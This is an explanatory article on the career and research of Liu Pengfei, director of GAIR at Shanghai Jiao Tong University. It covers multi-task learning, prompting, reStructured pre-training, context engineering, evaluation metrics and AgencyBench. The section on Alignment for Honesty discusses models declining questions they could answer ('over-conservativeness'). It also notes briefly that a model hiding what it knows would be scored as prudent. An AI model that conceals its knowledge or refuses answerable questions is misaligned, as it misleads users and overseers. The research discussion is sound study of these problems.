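# Liu Pengfei: career, research and public views of the director of GAIR at Shanghai Jiao Tong University

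## Career and early research, from Fudan to Shanghai Jiao Tong

Liu Pengfei, who publishes as Pengfei Liu, is an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and directs its Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR). Liu works on natural language processing, which aims to get computers to read and write human language. Liu became known for a 2021 survey of prompting, which means giving a language model a task by describing it in text. Liu also worked on ExplainaBoard, a tool for seeing where competing language systems succeed and fail. In 2024, GAIR began a public attempt to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

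Nearly all of this is joint work. Liu is often the first author on the older papers and usually the last on more recent ones, a position that in this field tends to go to the head of the group.

### Posts

Liu trained at Fudan University in Shanghai. Liu, Qiu and Huang (2017), in *Adversarial Multi-task Learning for Text Classification*, gave Fudan's School of Computer Science as their address. Xipeng Qiu and Xuanjing Huang were Liu's regular collaborators in these years: at least one of them is a co-author on every paper from 2015 to 2018 under Liu's entry in DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science. (That sets aside some papers with Helen Meng, many of them on speech, which sit in the same entry but are probably a namesake's. The name is a common one.)

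After Fudan, Liu was a postdoc in the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, a post still listed on Liu's GitHub profile. Liu's main collaborator there was Graham Neubig, an associate professor who wanted language technology to work for speakers of the thousands of languages it serves badly (Aupperlee, 2021, *Neubig Named Finalist for Blavatnik National Awards for Young Scientists*). Their first joint papers date from 2020. By November 2022 both were also affiliated with a company called Inspired Cognition, which *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) lists alongside Carnegie Mellon. In the method that paper describes, a language model writes a short program and a computer runs it to do the calculation.

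Liu then returned to Shanghai. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists Liu as a member of its Qingyuan Institute of Science and Technology, within the School of Electronic Information and Electrical Engineering, and lists Liu's research area as the pre-training, generation and evaluation of natural language. GAIR was active by 2024, when Liu and colleagues were releasing code under the lab's account, GAIR-NLP.

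Liu also leads a team at the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII, 上海创智学院). SII trains students in AI, and its executive deputy head, Ding Xiaodong, told Xinhua that it is not the AI school of any one university (新浪网, *上海探索AI人才培养新模式*, 2026). SII also builds systems with universities, including an education model it released with East China Normal University in 2025 (邹, *一名“90后”的WAIC进阶之路*, 2026).

### Labels, language models and training

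One of the simplest tasks in Liu's early research was deciding whether a review is favourable. Researchers train a neural network to do this rather than writing rules. The network is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers show it reviews already labelled positive or negative, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the parameters until the network's output agrees with the labels. To compare two such networks, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Here the test problems are a few hundred reviews kept out of training, and the score is the number of mistakes.

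A language model is more general. It assigns probabilities to text, so after "the cart is simple and easy to" a good model gives "use" a far higher probability than "sing". It can also generate text by adding one likely piece after another. Developers first train the model on large amounts of unlabelled text, a stage called pre-training. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as labelled reviews for judging reviews, or news articles paired with summaries for summarizing.

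In 2017 this two-stage recipe was not yet the norm. Liu and colleagues started their networks with ready-made word vectors, lists of 200 numbers that place words with similar uses near one another. Everything else began as random numbers and had to be learned from the labelled reviews, about 1,400 for each kind of product. That is very little for a network to learn English from, which explains why so much of Liu's early work is about using one task to improve performance on another.

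### Sharing what is learned across tasks

In this approach, called multi-task learning, researchers train a network on several related tasks at once, hoping that what helps with one will help with the rest. Book reviews and kitchen reviews differ in vocabulary, but "great" is praise in both, so a network trained on both has more examples of the word to learn from.

Liu, Qiu and Huang had published two designs in 2016. The first built multi-task systems for text classification out of long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process a sentence word by word and keep a running memory of it. In the second, separate networks exchanged information by reading from and writing to a shared external memory. In the 2017 paper, Liu and colleagues criticized both designs. They argued that the designs determined what the tasks had in common only by deciding which parameters the tasks would share,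 and that nothing in the training checked what ended up in the shared part.

Their example is the word "infantile". Infantile humour is an insult in a film review, but an infantile cart in a review of baby products is just a cart for infants. If the shared part of the network learns to treat "infantile" as a sign of a bad review, it applies that meaning to every other task and uses up capacity that could have gone to something common to all of them.

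### The 2017 method, step by step

Each review goes through two LSTMs. All the tasks share one, and the other is private to the review's task, so sixteen tasks need one shared LSTM and sixteen private ones. After the last word, each LSTM produces a list of numbers, called features, that represents the whole review. A small output layer takes the two lists, joined end to end, and gives the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

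So far this is the ordinary shared-private design, and it has the fault just described. The shared LSTM can store anything that reduces the error, including "infantile". Liu and colleagues wanted the shared features to contain only what the tasks have in common, but no one can list in advance everything specific to films or prams.

An adversary gets round this. It is a second, small classifier, the discriminator, which receives only the shared features and has to say which task the review came from. If it can tell a pram review from a film review, then something specific to prams or films has leaked into the shared features. Training therefore pulls in two directions at once:

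$$\min_{\theta_s}\ \max_{\theta_D}\ \sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log D_k(s_i^k)$$

Here $s_i^k$ is the list of shared features for review $i$ of task $k$, and $D_k$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct task. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters, $\theta_D$, to increase the sum, which improves its guesses, and the shared LSTM's parameters, $\theta_s$, to decrease it. In practice one training pass does both, because a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the correction passed from the discriminator back to the shared LSTM. Training should settle where the discriminator can no longer tell the tasks apart.

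Training the discriminator requires knowing only where a review came from, not whether it is favourable. Reviews without a positive or negative label can therefore help train it, and they are much easier to collect.

The adversary keeps task-specific material out of the shared features. It does nothing about the opposite leak, since "great" could still turn up in every private LSTM as well as in the shared one. For this Liu and colleagues added a penalty on overlap:

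$$L_{diff} = \sum_{k} \left\lVert S_k^{\top} H_k \right\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $S_k$ holds the shared features of one review from task $k$, and each row of $H_k$ holds the private features of the same review. Multiplying the two matrices compares every shared feature with every private one across the reviews. The penalty is the sum of the squares of the results, so it is zero only when no private feature moves in step with a shared one. The full quantity that training minimizes is

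$$L = L_{task} + \lambda L_{adv} + \gamma L_{diff}$$

where $L_{task}$ is the ordinary classification error and $L_{adv}$ is the adversarial term. The weights are small, 0.05 for $\lambda$ and 0.01 for $\gamma$, so getting the reviews right remains the main business.

Most of these parts came from earlier work, which Liu and colleagues credited. Adversarial training came from work on generating images and other data, and the reversal layer and overlap penalty came from research on moving a classifier from one domain to another. Liu and colleagues extended the adversary from two classes to many tasks and used it inside a shared-private network for text.

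### What the tests showed

The benchmark had sixteen parts. Fourteen were Amazon reviews of different goods, from books to baby products, and two were film reviews. Each part had 400 test reviews. The average error rates were as follows.

| System | Average error over 16 tasks |
|---|---|
| Separate network for each task (mean of three designs) | 18.0% |
| One LSTM shared by all tasks | 15.3% |
| Shared and private LSTMs | 14.9% |
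| Shared and private LSTMs, with adversary and overlap penalty | 13.9% |

The full method beat the single-task average on all sixteen tasks. Sharing without adversarial training accounts for 3.1 of the 4.1 points gained. Adversarial training adds the last point, which is meaningful on a benchmark like this, at about 64 reviews out of 6,400. That gain is fairly even across tasks, with improvements on fourteen and losses on two (music and sports). Differences on a single task mean less, since one review is worth a quarter of a point.

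Liu and colleagues attribute the last point of improvement to adversarial learning. The comparison does not quite establish this, because the final system adds both the adversary and the overlap penalty to the one above it, and the results table has no row with only one of them.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the system on fifteen tasks, froze the shared LSTM, and used it on the sixteenth. With only a new output layer added, the average error was 14.7%, compared with 15.6% when the shared LSTM had been trained without the adversary. Adding a new private LSTM for the task reduced the error to 14.3%. Networks trained on the new task alone averaged 18.0%. Adversarial training helped less consistently here than in the main test. On electronics, for instance, the version trained without the adversary was better by 2.5 points when only the output layer was new.

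Liu and colleagues called the frozen layer "off-the-shelf knowledge". Pre-training on raw text also trains a model once and reuses the result on new tasks, but it doesn't need labels like those on the reviews they used in the first stage.

They also looked at which words activated particular features. In the plain shared-private network, the shared layer responded to "good" and "bad" but also to "cheap", "slow" and "infantile". With the adversary, the typical words in the shared layer were "good", "great", "love", "bad" and "poor", and "infantile" had moved to the private layer for films. In one test sentence, a parent gives five stars to a stroller in which the baby soon falls asleep. The plain network classified this review as negative, apparently because "asleep" is a bad sign in other kinds of review, while the adversarial network classified it correctly. These are a few selected examples,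 but they show the mechanism working as the argument requires.

A larger reservation is that all sixteen tasks involve judging whether opinions of different goods are favourable. A common core might not be as easy to isolate if one task were sentiment classification and another were, say, finding people's names in a text.

Other researchers adopted the method as a standard multi-task learning technique. *Empirical Evaluation of Multi-task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats the adversarial loss and the overlap penalty as two separate techniques, and the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the design its own subsection. The method is now outdated for building review classifiers. A developer today would start from a language model already trained on text that uses "infantile" in thousands of contexts, and only then train it on labeled reviews.

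### From classification to summarization

Liu continued to work on multi-task learning until about 2020. In one 2019 paper, co-written with Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and others, tasks pass messages to one another. Another, with Tianxiang Sun as first author, searches for sparse patterns of sharing among tasks. By then, Liu was working mainly on summarization. DBLP lists eight of Liu's papers on the subject from 2019 and 2020, and Liu's pinned projects on GitHub include a reading list that aims to cover the whole literature.

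Extractive summarization systems select sentences from a document and present them unchanged. Abstractive systems write new sentences, which can make a summary more concise but can also introduce errors. Most of Liu's papers from these two years concern extractive systems. *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching* (2020), by Ming Zhong, Liu and colleagues, treated summarization as matching a summary to its document. The group also represented documents as graphs in work with Danqing Wang as first author. GSum, an abstractive system, followed in October 2020, and by then Neubig was a co-author.

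Liu also worked on a second group of papers, in which he built little and mostly examined whether existing results could be trusted. In 2019 he and his colleagues studied bias in the data behind summarization systems, and how those systems handle documents from a different source. In 2020 they tested systems across several datasets. The problem is the same as in the infantile cart example, but at the scale of whole collections of text. A system can do well by learning patterns specific to one source, and a test drawn from that same source will not reveal this.

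Liu brought the same suspicion to other tasks in his 2020 work with Jinlan Fu. In the title of one paper, they asked whether Chinese word segmentation, the task of finding word boundaries in a script without spaces, is a solved problem. In another, they and Neubig compared systems for recognizing names across several datasets and tried to make the differences interpretable. That year Liu and Neubig also examined how summaries are scored in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, with Manik Bhandari as first author. Summarization researchers rely heavily on automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score generated text without a human judge, so a faulty metric casts doubt on every ranking based on it.

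## The 2021 survey of prompting and what followed from it

By 2021, researchers had found that a language model could do tasks no one had trained it for if they worded the task suitably. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gave this research a common vocabulary and notation. Neubig was the last author, and five of the six authors were at Carnegie Mellon. The survey came out in July 2021, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2023.

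### Four paradigms

Liu and colleagues divided the history of the field into four paradigms, according to what researchers spend their effort designing.

| Paradigm | What researchers design | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning without neural networks | Features | Word identity, part of speech, sentence length |
| Supervised learning with neural networks | Architecture | Convolutional, recurrent or attention-based networks |
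| Pre-train and fine-tune | Training objective | Guessing hidden words, predicting the next sentence |
| Pre-train, prompt and predict | Prompt | A text with a blank, a text to continue |

Early systems had too few labelled examples to learn much on their own, so researchers chose which properties of a text the systems would use. Neural networks learned such features themselves, and researchers shifted their effort to designing the network's architecture. Liu's 2017 review classifier is a good example, since its novelty is mostly in how it combines shared and private parts.

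Liu and colleagues dated a first "sea change" to 2017–2019, when pre-training on raw text became standard. Researchers then had to decide what a model should be trained to predict. A model meant for summarization, for instance, does better if its pre-training includes picking out a document's important sentences.

Liu and colleagues believed that a second sea change was under way. Researchers were rewording tasks to resemble the text a model had learned from, instead of adapting the model to each task. To find the emotion in "I missed the bus today", one adds "I felt so" and lets the model supply the next word. To translate the sentence into French, one puts "English:" before it and "French:" after it. A single model can then do many tasks with few labelled examples or none, but someone has to find wording that works, as Liu and colleagues immediately pointed out.

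### Prompting in three steps

The formal account starts with an input $x$, in this example the review "I love this movie." The aim is to predict an output $y$, a label ranging from ++ (very positive) to −− (very negative).

The first step is to put $x$ into a template. With the template "[X] Overall, it was a [Z] movie.", the review goes into slot [X] and slot [Z] stays empty. The resulting prompt, $x' = f_{\text{prompt}}(x)$, is "I love this movie. Overall, it was a [Z] movie."

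The second step is to search a set of permitted answers, $\mathcal{Z}$, for the one that makes the completed text most probable:

$$\hat{z} = \underset{z \in \mathcal{Z}}{\operatorname{search}}\ P(f_{\text{fill}}(x', z); \theta)$$

Here $f_{\text{fill}}$ puts the answer $z$ into the slot, and $P$ is the probability that a language model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the whole text. The third step maps the winning answer to an output. Suppose the model gives the five completed texts these probabilities, which are invented and stated in trillionths:

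| Answer $z$ | Invented probability | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | 2 | ++ |
| good | 9 | + |
| OK | 1 | ~ |
| bad | 3 | − |
| horrible | 1 | −− |

The search picks "good", which the mapping turns into +, but the survey labels this review ++, so the system is slightly wrong. The numbers are invented, but the template has a real weakness. "A excellent movie" is ungrammatical, so a language model will tend to give it a low probability however enthusiastic the review is. Another of the survey's templates, "[X] The movie is [Z].", avoids this problem. One could also keep the original template and let "fantastic" and "wonderful" also count as ++.

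Liu and colleagues used "prompt engineering" to mean choosing the template, and "answer engineering" to mean choosing the permitted answers and how they map to outputs. For translation, the third step, mapping the answer to an output, is trivial because the answer that fills the slot is already the output.

### Kinds of prompt

The film template is a cloze prompt, which has its slot in the middle of the text. In a prefix prompt the slot comes at the end, as in "Finnish: [X] English: [Z]". The better choice depends partly on how the model was trained. Google's BERT learned by restoring hidden words using the text on both sides, which is very close to filling in a cloze prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 predicts text from left to right, so prefix prompts suit it. Many left-to-right models were also too large for most researchers to fine-tune, or their owners had not released them, so prompting was often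 the only practical option.

Most prompts are ordinary text, which people can write by hand or find with a program. One method scans a large body of text such as Wikipedia for words that tend to come between an input and its correct output, to use as a template. Another translates an existing prompt into a second language and back, then keeps whichever version scores best on the training examples. A third replaces phrases in the prompt with alternatives from a thesaurus, which Liu's group had done in BARTScore, its method for scoring generated text.

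A prompt doesn't have to consist of words at all. Since a model handles words as vectors, researchers can train vectors that correspond to no word and put those in front of the input. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021, does this with the objective

$$\max_{\phi}\ \log P(y \mid x; \theta; \phi)$$

where $\theta$, the model's own parameters, stays fixed and training changes only $\phi$, the prefix. One large model can then serve many tasks, each with its own small prefix. This gives up some of the original appeal of prompting, because training the prefix takes labelled examples and no one can read the result. Li and Liang also found that with little data, learned prefixes depended more on their starting values than prompts made of real words did.

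### What lasted and what aged

Prompting was already in use before the survey. The GPT-3 paper had shown in 2020 that one model could handle a wide variety of tasks through prompts, and other researchers had used fill-in-the-blank prompts to see what facts a model held. Liu and colleagues organized the existing methods with a notation that lets a reader see when two methods with unrelated names differ only in how they look for a template. They classified other people's experiments and ran no comparison of their own, so the survey does not settle which method works best.

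Much of the survey's detail was soon outdated. In 2022 OpenAI released models trained to follow instructions, first InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. Users could now ask whether a review was favourable instead of phrasing the question as an unfinished review. People mostly stopped using templates with slots and automated searches for wording for everyday use. Researchers still often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the options, which is the survey's second step.

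The forecast that prompting would replace fine-tuning was about half right. People do use language models by prompting them, but the models follow instructions because developers fine-tuned them to. The survey called this combination "fixed-prompt LM tuning", in which developers fine-tune a model on tasks already worded as prompts. The survey's central idea, that a general model can receive its task as text, is now commonplace.

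### Restructuring the data instead of the question

If a model learns from raw text, no one can be sure in advance which wording will draw out what it has learned. In *reStructured Pre-training*, Yuan and Liu (2022) addressed this problem by changing the training data. They described pre-training as storing data and later use as accessing it, and argued that good storage should make the data easy to access.

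Synced's *CMU's Novel 'ReStructured Pre-training' NLP Approach Scores 40 Points Above Student Average* (2022) lists the method's three steps as restructure, pre-train and fine-tune. Yuan and Liu first collected "signals", their term for information that already comes attached to a text. A film review has a rating, a news article has a summary, and a how-to page has a goal and a list of steps. They put all of these signals into one format and trained on the result. In a sample from their repository, *reStructured Pretraining (All are in the Paper)* (2022), a review of a cast-iron skillet follows the word "TEXT", and a question about whether it is positive follows the word "QUERY". A user who follows the same format has much less guessing to do. The last step is optional further training on labelled data in that format.

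Collecting the data took several months and produced 46.9 million samples of 29 types, nearly half of them Wikipedia passages paired with the names of people, places and other entities. Yuan and Liu reported that the resulting models beat strong competitors on 52 of 55 datasets, including T0, a model fine-tuned on many tasks worded as prompts. This result is the best evidence for the method because it covers so many kinds of task.

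Yuan and Liu's system, Qin, drew attention for its results on the English paper of the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. It scored 138.5 out of 150 on one of the 2018 papers. Across papers it averaged 40 points more than students and 15 more than GPT-3, which has 16 times as many parameters. On the June 2022 paper, which pupils had sat two weeks before the preprint appeared, Qin scored 134 and GPT-3 scored 108. The 2022 result is more convincing than the 2018 one because the questions were too new to have been in older training data.

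The exam comparison with GPT-3 is weaker evidence for restructured pre-training than it looks. *reStructured Pretraining (All are in the Paper)* describes three separate exam models, one each for reading questions, gap-filling and writing. Each has 11 billion parameters, so together they are closer to a fifth of GPT-3's size. The writing model was trained on sample essays from past gaokao papers, and the reading model on multiple-choice datasets that T0's developers had also used. GPT-3 had no such preparation. The comparison shows that specialised models can beat a much larger general one on an exam they were trained for, which is useful to know but is a different claim from the one about storing data.

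The models take only text, so for the listening questions they presumably worked from transcripts, which is easier than following speech. The public version of the test, ExpressAI's *Gaokao Benchmark for AI*, scores essays by default with BLEU, an automatic metric that counts short runs of words shared with a reference text. A good essay that makes different points from the reference would score badly. Developers can request that schoolteachers mark their system's essays.

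English is also only one of six subjects that a gaokao candidate takes, according to *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (2023). On that benchmark's English questions, seven open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters scored 17% to 35%. The questions differ from Qin's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a model of this size needed special training to do well.

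Later work gives a reason not to interpret such marks as one would a pupil's. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) found that models with high totals still scored inconsistently, with larger swings between questions of similar difficulty. By 2025, the essay, at least, no longer needed a specialised system. In a test for the newspaper 新京报, *深度推理模型写高考英语作文谁更强?* (2025), two English teachers blind-marked essays that six general reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, wrote on that year's Beijing question.

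Yuan and Liu also proposed a law of progress, that technology always moves towards letting developers build better and more general systems "by doing fewer things". The four paradigms are the obvious evidence, but they fit this law only loosely. Each one removed one kind of engineering and introduced another, and this advance took its authors months of data collection.

### From prompts to context

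In 2025, many people who build on language models began to talk about context engineering instead of prompt engineering. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, with promoting the term that June. The change reflects how people now use models. Along with the user's request, a model may receive standing instructions, retrieved documents, earlier conversation and the output of other programs, so the wording of the request is only a small part of its input.

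Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, argued that the practice is decades older than the name. Liu is the corresponding author of this report, which came out in October 2025. It defines context engineering as the systematic design of how a system collects, stores, manages and uses context, so that machines understand more and do their tasks better. Context itself is

$$C = \bigcup_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{rel}} \text{Char}(e)$$

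where $\mathcal{E}_{rel}$ is the set of things relevant to an interaction and $\text{Char}(e)$ is the information that describes one of them. If a programmer asks a command-line assistant to search for related documentation, the relevant things include the programmer, the current folder, the available tools and the record of the session. This closely follows a definition that the computer scientist Anind Dey gave in 2001. Context engineering then takes $C$ and a task and produces a function for processing the context, built from any combination of operations.

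The formula is deliberately broad, which lets Hua and colleagues put the menus of the 1990s, the prompts of 2021 and present-day agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) into one history. But it also rules out almost nothing, and no one could use it to predict which of two designs will work better.

The history has four stages. In the first, from the 1990s to 2020, people had to translate what they wanted into a rigid form, such as a rule that silences a phone when its location is the office. In the second, which began with GPT-3 in 2020, systems can handle ordinary language and some missing information. In the third, still to come, machines would take in a situation as fully as a person does. In the fourth, which Hua and colleagues label speculative, machines would understand people's intentions better than the people themselves do and would build contexts for them. The researchers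 see an early sign of this in professional Go players who learn strategies from AI.

Hua and colleagues link the stages by claiming that context engineering is "entropy reduction". They argue that people fill in what a speaker leaves out but machines do this badly, so someone has to prepare the information for them, and better machines need less preparation. The claim is plausible, and the decline of the prompt template fits it, but it remains an analogy because they measure neither entropy nor human effort. They rate the first two stages' tolerance for raw context only as "relatively low" and "relatively high".

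The practical chapters rely more on evidence, all of it from other people's work. Hua and colleagues cite an observation that AI coding often gets worse once the context window (the text a model can take in at one time) is more than about half full. They also cite a report that DeepSeek-v3 performed worse when it had more than 30 tools to choose from and almost always failed with more than 100. Their advice on storing context is sensible. They note, for example, that timestamps are easy to add and preserve order but don't capture meaning, while question-and-answer pairs are easy to search but break up the flow of ideas. However, they ran no experiments to compare these options.

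The boldest claim is the epigraph, "A person is the sum of their contexts", which is signed "Authors". Hua and colleagues draw it from Marx's remark that the human essence is the ensemble of social relations. Near the end they go further, writing that the human mind may not be uploaded "but the human context can", and that a person's conversations and decisions could keep interacting with the world through AI after the person dies.

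Few would dispute that people are shaped by their dealings with others, but the claim that a person is nothing more than those dealings is a philosophical position, and the report supports it only with the quotation. Whether stored records could stand in for someone is partly an empirical question. One could give a model a person's records up to a certain date and see how well it predicts what the person did next. Hua and colleagues propose no such test, and some of the open problems they list count against the idea for now. Most systems still learn about users only from what they type, and users often can't say clearly what they want.

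## Work on evaluation, from ExplainaBoard to tests of agents

Much of Liu's work since 2020 is about how to test language systems and how far to trust the results. In 2021, researchers mostly tracked progress on leaderboards, public tables that rank systems by a single benchmark score. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2021) objected in *ExplainaBoard* that one score hides where a system fails. A high rank also brings so much prestige that researchers can end up chasing the score and learning little about their systems.

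### Breaking up the score

ExplainaBoard is software with a public website that builds on Liu's earlier work with Jinlan Fu on recognizing names. It needs a system's answer to every test item, not just the final score. Researchers choose an attribute of the items, such as the length of a name or of the sentence containing it. The software groups the items by that attribute and scores each group separately. To compare two systems, it subtracts one system's score from the other's within each group.

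Suppose two systems search a text for 1,000 names and find these numbers of them (all invented):

| Names in the text | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 short names | 760 (95%) | 730 (91%) |
| 200 long names | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

A leaderboard would show a tie, but someone looking for the full names of ministries and universities should use system B.

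That advice holds only if the gap on long names isn't due to luck. ExplainaBoard checks this by bootstrapping. Many times over, it draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and scores the system on it. The confidence interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of these scores. With 200 long names, the intervals would be roughly 64–76% for A and 80–90% for B, so the gap is probably real. With only 20 long names, the same percentages would mean 14 and 17 correct answers, and the intervals would overlap heavily.

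Liu and colleagues compared the three best systems on a standard test of name recognition. LUKE ranked first overall but did worse than the second-place system, FLERT, on the names of people. LUKE did worse on long names than on short ones. Combining the three systems' answers by vote set a new record for the test.

The first release seems to have covered 9 tasks and 41 datasets. An upgrade soon expanded coverage to 12 tasks, 50 datasets, 40 languages and more than 400 systems. Liu and colleagues had to build 265 of those systems because researchers rarely published the individual answers that the software needs.

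Grouping shows where a system fails but not why. Long names may be hard because of their length or because each one is rare in the training data, and a chart of scores by length can't separate the two causes. ExplainaBoard also has nine attributes for name recognition alone, and with so many groups, a few gaps will look meaningful by chance.

### Scoring text with a language model

Unlike a name, a good summary can be worded in many ways, so BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text, can give a good summary a low score. *BARTScore* (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) instead uses a language model trained to turn one text into another. Given an article, the model should assign a high probability to a good summary of it.

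*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the formula as

$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, r)$$

$y$ is the text to score, made of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $r$ is the text to compare it with. The model, BART, gives each token in $y$ a probability based on $r$ and the tokens before it. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is negative, and closer to zero is better. Scoring a summary with the article as $r$ tests whether the summary is faithful to the article, while scoring a human-written reference with the summary as $r$ tests whether the summary left anything out. BARTScore beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 test settings.

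Averaging token scores is a weakness of BARTScore, because one false word can ruin a summary and barely change its average. In an invented example, a 40-token summary scores −1 on every token except one wrong name, which scores −8. Its average is about −1.18, so it would rank above a correct summary in slightly unusual wording that scores −1.3 throughout. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation* extends BARTScore with an error analysis that treats serious and small mistakes differently.

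BARTScore also has no direct way to score a text on one particular quality. *GPTScore* (2023), by Fu, Liu and others, does this by describing the quality in a prompt. To judge a summary's factual accuracy, for instance, the prompt can be an instruction to write a summary that is consistent with the article. The score is again based on the log-probability of the text, but now with the description placed before it. The team tested the method with 19 models, 22 qualities and 37 datasets.

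Describing the quality being scored made little difference, at least with GPT-3. On translations, scores from five versions of the model had an average correlation of 0.27 with human ratings of accuracy, with or without the description (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Adding worked examples to the description raised the correlation to 0.30. For fluency, it was 0.11 without a description, 0.10 with one, and 0.16 with both a description and examples. These correlations are too weak to make the score of a single translation reliable.

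All such comparisons treat human ratings as the truth. But *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), with Yixin Liu as first author and Liu Pengfei as a co-author, found that when annotators rated summaries without detailed criteria, their ratings partly reflected preferences they had before reading the article. Someone who likes long, polished summaries may rate them highly whatever the article was about. Developers who tune a model on such ratings may therefore teach it to please annotators without making it better at summarizing.

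The remedy was to give annotators a list of single facts from a reference summary and have them check only which ones the system's summary contained. Annotators agree much more often on this task, but it measures only how much of the reference a summary includes, so a summary could score well and still be hard to read.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A model that invents an answer does more harm than one that admits ignorance, but ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish between them. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) tried to measure whether models admit ignorance and train them to do so. Liu is the corresponding author, Qiu and Neubig are co-authors, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It takes its definition of honesty from the *Analects* of Confucius, by which an honest model answers when it knows the answer and admits when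 it doesn't.

No one can look up what a model knows, so Yang and colleagues inferred it from whether the model answers correctly. They compared each model's answers before and after training and calculated two scores. The prudence score covers questions that the model missed before training and still doesn't answer correctly. It is the share of these on which the model now says that it doesn't know:

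$$S_{\text{prudence}} = \frac{N_{\text{declined}}}{N_{\text{declined}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The over-conservativeness score covers the questions that the model used to get right, and is the share that it now declines to answer. The honesty score combines them:

$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{prudence}} + (1 - S_{\text{over-consv.}})\right)$$

A model that never declines to answer scores 50%, as does one that always declines, because its excessive caution cancels out its perfect prudence.

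Yang and colleagues tried several ways to improve on this. The simplest was a prompt telling the model it may say it doesn't know. The others were fine-tuning methods that used 8,000 trivia questions, and each began by having the model answer every question ten times.

- **Absolute**: if at least one of the ten answers is correct, the question counts as known, and the model trains on one of its own correct answers. Otherwise it trains on an apology for not knowing.
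- **Confidence**: the same, but each known answer begins with a statement of confidence based on how many of the ten were correct. There was one version with percentages and one with words.
- **Multisample**: all ten answers go into the training data, with an apology in place of each wrong one. A question with nine correct answers thus contributes nine answers and one apology.

The main test used new questions from the same trivia collection and a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

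| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No honesty training | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

Multisample has the highest honesty score, but confidence in words seems the better choice overall. It scores within two points on honesty, keeps nearly all the accuracy, and leads the model to decline fewer questions it could answer. The gap in declined questions was larger on a second collection of general questions, where the model declined 24% of the questions it had previously got right with multisample and 14% with confidence in words.

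The effect extended beyond trivia. The model trained to express its confidence in words declined to answer 80% of questions about scientific papers published after its training, compared with 29% for the prompt alone. GPT-4 rated the trained model's helpfulness on ordinary requests, such as summaries and creative writing, at 8.61 out of 10, compared with 8.62 before training.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including the roughly 25% that it was very unlikely to know. Its accuracy fell to 87.7% on a set of questions that the original model always got right. They suggest that training a model to answer beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since fine-tuning can also damage a model's knowledge in other ways.

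They did not check whether the stated confidence was accurate, so a model that said "I'm about 90% confident" was not necessarily right nine times in ten. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) addressed this with a two-stage method that makes stated confidence more accurate using few labelled answers.

### What "alignment" means in this work

Yang and colleagues start from a value function $v(x, y)$, which gives 1 if a response $y$ to an input $x$ meets some human value and 0 if it doesn't. They define alignment as training the model, in one or more rounds, so that its responses score better on this function. The value here is honesty, but the same definition would work for harmlessness. *Truthful AI* (2021) instead uses "alignment" to mean matching an AI system's goals to those of the person it works for. A system aligned in that sense could still be untruthful if the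 person wanted to deceive others. A model could also satisfy the value function while having goals that nobody intended.

The difference matters most for lying, which Yang and colleagues left out. They argued that a model rarely gives a false answer when it knows the true one, unless someone has prompted or trained it to. Their measures depend on this assumption, which was reasonable for Llama 2 and trivia questions. A model that hid what it knew would count as ignorant, and its prudence score would rise every time it claimed not to know.

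Liu seems to have made no public statement on catastrophic AI risk. Yang and colleagues call honesty important for "reliable and safe AI", but the benefits they describe are practical, such as fewer invented facts and less need for users to check answers elsewhere.

### AgencyBench

On 20 January 2026 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, 上海创智学院, published an article about the work of Liu's team. Its title translates roughly as "Evaluation never ends, and its boundary sets the upper limit of intelligence". The article opens with a point from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, that abilities such as autonomy and flexibility make agents useful but also hard to evaluate.

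The benchmark behind the article is almost certainly *AgencyBench*, which Liu's team had released a few days earlier. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 20 specialists write its 138 tasks, which are grouped into 32 scenarios. Four other specialists reviewed each task, and all four had to approve it before it was included. The scenarios cover games, the visible and server sides of websites, other code, research, and the use of outside tools through a standard interface. In one, an agent builds the board game Gomoku over five tasks, each adding features to the result of the last. The paper appeared that July at ACL, a leading language-processing conference.

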